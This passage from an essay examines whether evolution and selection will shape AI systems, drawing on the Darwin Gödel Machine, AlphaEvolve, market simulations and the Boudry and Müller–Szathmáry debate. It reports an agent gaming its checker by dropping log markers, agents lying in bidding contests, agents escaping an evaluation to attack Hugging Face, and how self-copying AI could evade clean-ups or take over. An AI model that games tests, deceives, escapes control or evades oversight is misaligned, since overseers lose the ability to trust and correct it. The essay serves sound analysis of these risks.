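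This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's calculation, which assumes that a gene spreads only by descent. It also changes how often useful variants appear. Suppose one random edit in 10,000 improves a program, but one in 20 of a language model's edits does. Testing 10,000 of each would find, on average, one improvement among the random edits and 500 among the model's. The model's edits are better because they draw on information about what the program needs, and using that information is a form of design. So selection can be fast when a good designer supplies the variants, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's low opinion of blind mutation.

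His opinion of evolutionary algorithms has held up less well. He told his commenters that these algorithms were all right at designing programs of about 37 lines with a clear measure of success, but very bad at anything larger. Language models have raised that limit because they can propose sensible changes to a large program, which a random edit would almost certainly break.

### Selection as a check on faster methods

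Design works only if the designer is right about what will help. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern argues that selection is a useful check on design because it acts on real outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or defeat.

But selection extracts very little information from each outcome. A company that finds out only whether it has gone bankrupt gets one bit of information about millions of decisions, and can't tell whether the accountant or the location was at fault. Methods that trace results back to their causes learn much more from each trial. In one comparison that Gwern cites, programs learning video games needed three to ten times as many attempts when they were trained by evolution as when the training method adjusted their networks directly. PILCO, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole on a moving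 cart in as few as ten attempts, while simpler learning methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computing that it can't handle much harder problems.

Fast methods often work towards a substitute for the real goal, because the substitute gives more frequent feedback. Gwern's example is a 2018 experiment in which a population of 30 programs learned to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake. Each program learned quickly from the points it scored during a match, but it could score many points and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. After each set of matches, the system therefore replaced weak programs with altered copies of those that won. The alterations included changes to how much each kind of point counted in a program's learning, so selecting for wins corrected the substitute goal.

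Selection can accumulate improvements only if the things it acts on are copied faithfully. Gwern notes that companies vary and go bankrupt but can't replicate themselves, since a new division may lack whatever made its parent successful. He uses this to explain why the best-run companies haven't taken over every industry. An investor could copy a company staffed by programs much more faithfully, so selection among such companies might work faster than among companies today.

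How well selection works as a check depends on which outcome determines survival. For example, bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, sometimes after decades, but a company that profits by deceiving its customers may survive.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this about an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

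The system began with a single coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. The system could change the program, including its tools, prompts and the steps it followed, but not the model's weights.

In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well enough on those. Any agent that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

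On SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs on Python software, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. When the researchers ran both agents on all of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was nearly a third smaller, as the breeder's equation predicts if part of the best agent's earlier score came from luck or the choice of tasks.

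Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. One let the agent replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and had a second model choose the best attempt.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one test, the original agent made every change, so better agents never became better at modifying themselves. Scores rose at first but soon flattened, which is evidence that improvements in the full system led to further improvement. In another test, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the winner's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. An operator who kept only the best agent would have discarded them, much as harsh competition eliminates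 partly evolved eyes in *Studies On Slack*.

The evolved program also worked with models that were not used in the search. Without further rounds of selection, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%, which is an example of horizontal transfer. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

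The search took about two weeks on SWE-bench and produced an agent roughly as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best proprietary ones. People chose the tests, the rule for picking parents and the rule for entering the archive, and the agents couldn't edit any of them.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants), much as cattle breeders judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

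### When the test is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent fooled the test. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the results, so the researchers searched for an agent that would stop doing this. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its program recorded special markers in the log. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted this as faked tool use.

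One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had stopped recording the markers that the checker needed to detect the imitation. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. Agents fooled the test more often when the code was visible.

A farmer who selects hens by the number of eggs in each nest will also favour hens that push their neighbours' eggs into their own nests. Selection then follows the equation exactly, but acts on the wrong trait. Better designers make this problem worse because they find more ways to raise the score.

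### AlphaEvolve and the systems that followed it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that language models alter some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the system keeps only correct programs that rank near the top, but can preserve variety by dividing them into separate populations or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

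| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The agent's own tools, prompts and working methods | A program that solves the user's problem |
| Where changes come from | The parent agent, after it studies its test logs | Language models that alter some of the better programs |
| What scores them | Programming benchmarks | An evaluator, usually the user's |
| What survives | Every agent that runs and can still edit code | Correct programs that rank near the top |

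*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a faster method can help produce the next model. AlphaEvolve therefore contributes to self-improvement even though it doesn't rewrite itself.

People still do a lot of the work. They give AlphaEvolve a problem statement and a first program, which is usually a naive solution. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use it, experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and which rewards would guide it to valid solutions. An evaluator that times a program is easy to write, but one that measures the quality of an insurance policy would be much harder.

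The method itself has spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

High scores don't show how these systems make progress. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve, on problems from mathematics and programming contests. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the language model added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage, whereas a programmer would usually remember having tried them recently. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

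Much of the late progress in mathematics also came from adjusting numbers. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their numerical settings by Bayesian optimisation, which models how the settings affect the score and uses that model to choose what to try next. With only 24 trials each, 13 of 15 programs equalled or beat the final result of the whole run. One adjusted program reached a score of 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the evolutionary run. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score than the average edit, but the systems spent more of their effort on settings.

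Even so, these searches depended much less on lucky accidents than natural evolution does. The researchers took 36 points at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, yet its new programs typically recovered 76% of the original's score. A species that misses a lucky mutation may wait thousands of years for another, whereas a language model can usually find a different solution that is nearly as good.

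On the contest problems, too, the results depended heavily on the evaluator. When the researchers rescored some of the runs with the contests' private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, fitting their programs to the public tests at the expense of the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

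### How far AI research runs by itself

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. AI can lead a larger share of the work without making it much faster. In the system card, a report published with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

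*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to work out whether such gains could sustain themselves. It lists several measures of how much AI helps. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a gain of about fourfold. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The trend is clearly upwards, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because people may misjudge their own productivity and more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

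Their model describes a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI with the same computing, and the more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress speeds up by itself, without extra people or computing, if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training an AI to a given level of capability takes half as much computing. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage change in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%, and the elasticity $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage change in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

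Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents launched.

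At 9%, the product is about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The loop would more than double the effect of what people put in, but progress would still slow down if they stopped adding researchers and computing.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the first term to $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold because the same progress would have taken more work. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted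 to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues stress these uncertainties, and because the 9% appears to be rising, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing to zero, the total would only halve. Experiments may also slow improvement, because a model that writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the results. The paper cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments.

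Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which is also where AlphaEvolve and similar systems do best. A company can test in seconds whether new code runs faster, but it may have to train a new neural network to find out whether its design is better. Progress might therefore accelerate in coding and parts of mathematics but not in work like settling insurance claims, where the insurer may not learn for years whether a decision was right.

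All this self-improvement is centrally directed, so it is weak evidence about what a decentralised AI could do. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their models work on, how much computing power each project gets and which changes go into the next model. The Darwin Gödel Machine explored many branches at once, but it used one rule to choose parents and one benchmark to score their offspring. Independent systems, each with its own budget and test, might explore more widely. But with nobody to notice when a test stopped working, an agent like the one that dropped its markers could keep multiplying until it failed at something important.

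## Who selects which AI systems spread

A company can withdraw a faulty version of its model if somebody notices the fault. It has less influence after release, when customers decide which products to keep, rivals imitate the popular ones and hobbyists modify any model they can download. The debate is over whether the systems that spread most will be the ones that harm people.

### The case that competition favours selfish AI

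Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish if two premises are true. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI systems. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the premise about selection with Lewontin's three conditions and a forecast. He expects many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users have different needs. He thinks a generation of these systems could last only minutes, and that the original developers' intentions will matter less as AI systems take over the design of their successors. He contrasts this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose trustworthy researchers supply the whole world with one safe AI at a reasonable price. He considers this scenario highly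 improbable, and expects less scrupulous agents to win if even a few developers build them.

A "selfish" agent, in the technical sense used here, behaves in ways that increase its own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to be selfish. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. By the same definition, an AI that puts somebody out of work is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* even includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, since people lose some control as a result. A tractor is also selfish in this broad sense, so Hendrycks's alarming conclusion requires a narrower kind of selfish behaviour, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

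An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Suppose two purchasing agents compete for clients, and one breaks an environmental rule whenever the expected fine is smaller than the saving. If a breach saves $100,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $1 million fine, the lawbreaker gains $50,000 on average, and clients who look only at costs will prefer it. If inspectors catch 20% of breaches, the expected fine rises to $200,000 and both agents obey the rule. The lawbreaker then has no advantage, at least until an agent appears that is better at hiding from inspectors.

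Evolution sometimes produces altruism, mainly towards relatives or those who return favours. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold for AIs that surpass humans in every kind of thinking. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) concludes that some misalignment is inevitable given natural selection.

### Twenty agents in a market

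In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how much a payment rule can change a population of AI agents. Each run started with 20 agents, each holding 1,000 units of currency. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same sum involving five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model write a variation of it, and gave that to a replacement agent.

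In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free. In another, wrong answers were free, but each output token cost one unit. The researchers also ran a version without money, replacing two agents at random every round. They repeated each version ten times.

| Rule | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
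| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging agents for text made their arithmetic worse, although nobody selected for that. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, and the charge bankrupted the agents that did so. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Even then the average agent was losing 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less. The rise under random replacement could be due to chance, but rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough, in which case selection caused only part of the improvement to 94%.

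The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not have been scheming. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can spread a harmful trait without anyone intending it. But the researchers set the payment rule, and a different rule produced accurate agents. The buyers in the token market also paid for answers they never checked. An insurer that bought customer letters on those terms would soon be sending out cheap, nonsensical ones, but it could fix the problem by reading a sample.

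Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the model as well as the rule. Pilgrim and colleagues describe work by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a giving game over ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable trend. In a bidding contest run by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. So selection doesn't always favour selfishness, but liars have an advantage in a market where buyers can't verify claims.

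### Danger without high intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry less about today's product market than about a move from their breeder scenario to their ecosystem scenario, in which humans no longer control the copying. The abstract of *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, as posted on The Living Library, lists developments that push AI towards that scenario, including evolutionary searches for prompts and models, self-improving learning rules, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

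*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the paper, says that evolvable AI, unlike most organisms, could pass on traits acquired during use. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares horizontal transfer between AI systems to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model might work out which ability it needs to survive and then find existing code that provides it.

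None of this requires human-level intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the three researchers as saying that the complexity needed for open-ended evolution may be a more critical milestone than artificial general intelligence, which they call an arbitrary threshold. Their example is the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. This is the evolutionary version of the claim that an AI needn't be optimal to displace humans, since a program only has to keep making copies faster than people remove them.

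The rabies virus shows that something simple can be deadly, but not that it can replace its victims. Rabies evolved among mammals for a very long time, and humans now control it with vaccines. The press release adds that AI systems and humans share resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later divert some that humans need to survive. How soon depends on how much their needs overlap and how far the replicator can grow. A program that runs on spare processor time has few needs in common with people who depend on farmland, whereas machines that build their own power stations could have many.

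### Why a partial clean-up can make things worse

According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, any imperfect control over a replicator's copying will select most strongly for traits that defeat the control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are loose on the internet, and a hundred of them carry a change that makes them harder to detect. Every week, security companies delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the altered ones. Before the next clean-up, the survivors of both kinds multiply tenfold. The ordinary copies therefore decline by a factor of ten each week, while the altered ones increase fivefold. After the second clean-up only 1,250 copies remain, so the clean-ups seem to be working. After the fourth there are 6,260, and all but ten are altered.

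In this example, the companies would win by deleting more than 90% of every kind of copy at each clean-up, because each kind would then shrink from week to week. This is difficult because they would have to do the same to every new variant, including ones they have never seen. They could also win by slowing the copying. If the altered copies only tripled between clean-ups, deleting 70% of them would stop their growth.

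### Breeding and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development resembles the breeding of dogs much more than the evolution of germs. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is a way a population can be more or less like a typical case of natural selection. One is how accurately the members copy themselves. Another is whether their success depends on their own characteristics or on accident, and a third is whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness. Bacteria in a flask are close to the typical case, while empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

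Boudry and Friederich compare AI with paradigmatic evolution on several such dimensions and add a further one, how far intelligent agents direct the process.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Rare, and an important source of variation | Unclear whether they will matter beside deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
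| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Direction | Blind variation | Engineers who can partly foresee the effects of a change |

They conclude that AI development is only marginally Darwinian, so the usual products of blind selection, such as a drive for dominance, don't automatically follow. Meeting Lewontin's conditions is therefore not enough to show that machines will become selfish. But a less Darwinian process can still be more dangerous. The HUN-REN press release presents the same features that make AI development less Darwinian (large changes, borrowed code and deliberate design) as reasons for alarm, because they could make AI evolve faster than any organism. The framework shows where the analogy with nature is weak, but it is little help in judging how much harm a fast, directed process could do once people stopped directing it.

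An essay on Human Progress defines domestication as control over reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and they have little use for a dog that attacks people, so dogs have become docile. Pit bulls and rottweilers are exceptions because people bred them for aggression towards other animals. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam.

By this standard, nearly all current AI is domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers want helpful, obedient systems, though Boudry says the results can be annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. He argues that companies are competing to make AI safer, citing the economist Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests. This is at least evidence that companies select for good scores, but a system can score well without doing what a test is meant to measure, as did the agent in the Darwin Gödel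 Machine experiment that got a perfect score and had stopped recording its markers.

### Many breeders and their mistakes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control animals through superior cognitive ability. If controllability declines as intelligence rises, developers may accidentally breed it out, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with accuracy.

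Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which developers have selected for strength for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that one kind of ability can grow without causing trouble, but a chess engine can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write code, spend money and talk to its supervisors. The token market also suggests that a harmful trait can spread without a desire for anything. Nobody has yet measured whether general ability and controllability are linked as accuracy and token use were. If they are, the domestication argument is weaker.

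The two sides also disagree about decentralised selection. Anyone can download an open-weights model and alter it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection among such models is more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry points out that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices. Different breeders want different things, so he expects their AIs to diverge rather than converge on one type that seeks dominance.

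This holds when the breeders' wishes differ. But many businesses want the same thing, cheaper output, and if cheap systems tend to be careless, they may all end up with careless systems without consulting each other. Boudry can still say that such harm comes from human motives like profit, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. The source of the harm may matter little to someone who has lost their job or savings, but it matters a great deal to a regulator, because a court can fine a tobacco company but not a self-copying program with no owner.

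### The 2026 exchange

Boudry condensed his essay into *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it, he wrote that the original paper overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July.

They reply that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. A hundred million uses would produce about a hundred catastrophes.

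In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He has a point about breeding in general, but a breeder who overlooks a bad temper gets one litter of dangerous dogs, while a company that overlooks a fault in a model can release that model to millions of users in a day.

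The disagreement about deception is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI's ability to deceive, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives the AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry says today's models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings is deceptive in the biological sense because the trick helps its genes spread, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody. Developers also select against deceptive behaviour by retraining models when they notice it.

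He is right that evolution can favour deception only if it affects copying, but that effect doesn't have to reach the model's weights. If a company keeps the sales prompts that win contracts and deletes the rest, prompts that lead to lies can spread even though the model never changes. Retraining can remove only the lies that developers detect, so it may favour subtler ones. Neither side has shown which effect is larger in actual products.

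The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record because it ignores the harm of going without a technology, and he blames its use against nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But he makes an exception for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides are therefore closer on policy than on how likely the harm is.

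### Digital organisms, worms and feral dogs

Experiments with digital organisms show what can happen when nobody chooses which programs spread. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying code, and then programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Boudry accepts these results as genuine Darwinian evolution, and they are good evidence that selfishness can evolve in software without intelligence.

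They are weaker evidence that it would evolve on the open internet. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* says that Tierra and similar systems typically start from hand-crafted programs that can already replicate. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* notes that replication in Avida, another such system, is still mostly explicit, meaning that the researchers specify how copying works. Tierra's programs also ran in an environment that was built for copying and that they couldn't leave, whereas a program on the internet has to find a computer that will run it, and somebody may delete it.

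Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, have operated under the harsher conditions for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet, within about a day. Later worms infected millions. Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI and observes that defenders have always caught up long before every machine was infected, even when a virus could alter its own code.

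This record shows that copying alone isn't enough to take over, but that even a very stupid program can do expensive damage before anyone stops it. It is a seriously limited guide to AI, because worms that alter themselves mostly change their disguise. Once defenders learn to block a worm, a human programmer usually has to invent the next method of attack. An AI that could find new methods itself wouldn't need to wait for a programmer. But the defenders would have AI too, and Boudry expects well-behaved systems to hunt down the feral ones.

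Boudry adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. The comparison works for an AI that needs humans to run power stations and replace broken chips, because it could not survive without humans. It fails if machines can maintain themselves, because they would then be competitors, and competitors can drive each other out. Boudry concedes that humans helped to exterminate several large mammals in the late Pleistocene, but says that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs instead of slow-witted animals.

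An escaped AI might keep much of its training in helpfulness, which may offer some protection. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they inherit traits that breeders chose. But such traits fade over generations, so how long they last depends on how quickly the AI copies itself. Dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs, have had more than 3,000 years to become wild predators again. A program that copied itself hourly would pass through as many generations in a few months.

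### Can current AI copy itself?

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI models' success rate on tasks that make up self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that success in these controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

The caution matters because a real attempt has to complete every step. If there were five steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. A program that could try repeatedly might still succeed, unless it was incapable of one of the steps.

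Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as signs that the danger is close. In one, AI systems replicated without being explicitly instructed to, and in the other they made unauthorised copies of themselves on other computers. The researchers grant that these abilities didn't evolve, but say they make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. However, evolution requires variation as well as copying, and a lineage that loses copies faster than it makes them will die out.

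An accident in July 2026 has made Boudry's confidence in total domestication harder to defend. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's later essay calls this functional self-preservation and replication. But according to METR's investigation, published in August, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The escape was a failure of control, but it isn't evidence of evolution, which would also require altered copies that multiplied according to their own success.

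### How to tell if humans are losing control of the copying

Both camps believe that blind selection among AIs that reproduce without supervision would be dangerous, and that attempts to exterminate them would favour the hardiest. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or deliberate release. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, while Szathmáry fears that AI could replace or dominate humans. The main question for the near future is therefore whether people keep control over AI reproduction. Once they can no longer decide which systems get copied, or reverse a bad choice, the good intentions of the original breeders offer much less protection.

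The HUN-REN press release calls for this control to be centralised, absolute and complete. Such a rule would be very hard to apply to open-weights models, which people have already copied to computers worldwide. Rana and Singh propose narrower limits that an auditor could check. AI systems could not obtain cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant. Developers would also keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models.

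These proposals suggest two signs of weakening control. One is a running copy that no person or company admits to paying for. The other is a gap in the pedigree, where a system has inherited a change that no developer made or approved. Gaps are becoming more likely because agents can now alter their own working methods between releases. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This is harmless while someone can inspect the changes and restore an earlier version, but riskier if the revised agent can also start new copies.

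Human control could weaken inside companies too, even if no AI escaped. If firms kept selling a model that had failed their own safety tests because their rivals were selling something similar, humans would still copy the model but would have lost much of their freedom to choose which systems spread.

In the open, the clearest measure would be the effect of clean-ups. If defenders delete most copies of a self-spreading AI and it stays rare, they are in the same position as with most computer viruses. If each clean-up removes a smaller share of copies than the one before, the survivors are probably evolving to evade it. The total number of copies can mislead. In the example of the rogue program, the total was still falling while the evasive kind multiplied fivefold every week.

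## Whether selection also works inside a single AI

Rogue programs can evolve on the internet because their copies compete with each other. One way to prevent this would be to have a singleton, one AI that runs everything. Landry and Ellen argue that a singleton wouldn't be safe either, because selection would act on its parts. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, concerns machinery that can sustain itself without humans. Ellen's essay *Deconfusing AI and evolution* calls such machinery "fully autonomous AI" and includes in it the mines, refineries, power stations and data centres that produce its replacement parts.

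Suppose a single AI runs 10,000 power stations, each with a controller that learns on the job. One controller happens to learn to order spare parts long before it needs them. Its station breaks down less often, so the AI copies that controller's settings into new stations. After many rounds of building, most stations stockpile spare parts, and the mines that supply the metal have spread over land the AI never planned to take.

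### The steps of the argument

Will Petillo's summary of the theory, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, has nine steps. They can be condensed into six, some better supported than others.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. A self-sustaining AI consists of many parts, which it must replace as they wear out. | A definition, plus the fact that hardware wears out |
| 2. The parts vary in their physical make-up and in the code they hold. | Empirical, and hard to dispute |
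| 3. A part's effects on its surroundings influence whether that part, or its design, persists. | Empirical, but nobody knows how strong the influence is |
| 4. The AI can track and correct only some of those effects. | Empirical, and well supported |
| 5. The AI therefore can't stop the other effects from gradually changing what it does. | Asserted |
| 6. The effects that survive serve the physical needs of machines and are lethal to humans. | Empirical about the needs, asserted about the outcome |

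Ellen defends steps 2 and 3 by pointing out that selection would be absent only if none of the quadrillions or more of variants within the AI had even a tiny advantage over the others. This is a good reason to expect some selection, but not to expect enough of it to matter.

Step 4 follows from what control involves. To keep its effects in line with its goals, an AI has to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate what will happen, compare the result with what it wants and make corrections. Its sensors miss things and its models leave things out, however intelligent it is.

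Factories provide some evidence for step 6. Chipmakers melt silicon at about 1,400°C and use chemicals that would kill anyone who breathed them. Machines can also tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can. But people live safely a few miles from chip factories, so the theory has to explain why such conditions would spread everywhere. Petillo answers that humans protect their environment partly because they would die without it, whereas machines would not have that reason to stop spreading these conditions.

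None of the six steps requires an optimal AI. A clumsy, wasteful one would be enough if it could maintain itself, and it would probably control its parts less well than an optimal one. The AI needn't be unified either. The argument, as Petillo summarises it, doesn't depend on whether there is one AI or many, or on how hierarchical it is, and Ellen regards even a singleton as a changing population of components.

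Self-sufficiency is a demanding condition, though. Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build a fully autonomous AI in the next few years, and he cites Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never do so. The supply chains would be very expensive, and a company can't lay off its machines in a recession. Human workers can also handle unexpected problems, and they heal and feed themselves.

### Would a well-designed AI prevent it?

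Critics have raised several objections in forum discussions with Ellen and Landry. One is that if humans can foresee this drift, so can a superintelligent AI that wants them to survive. A reader of Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggests that the AI could keep most of its industry on uninhabited planets or, if all else failed, set the world on a better course and shut itself down.

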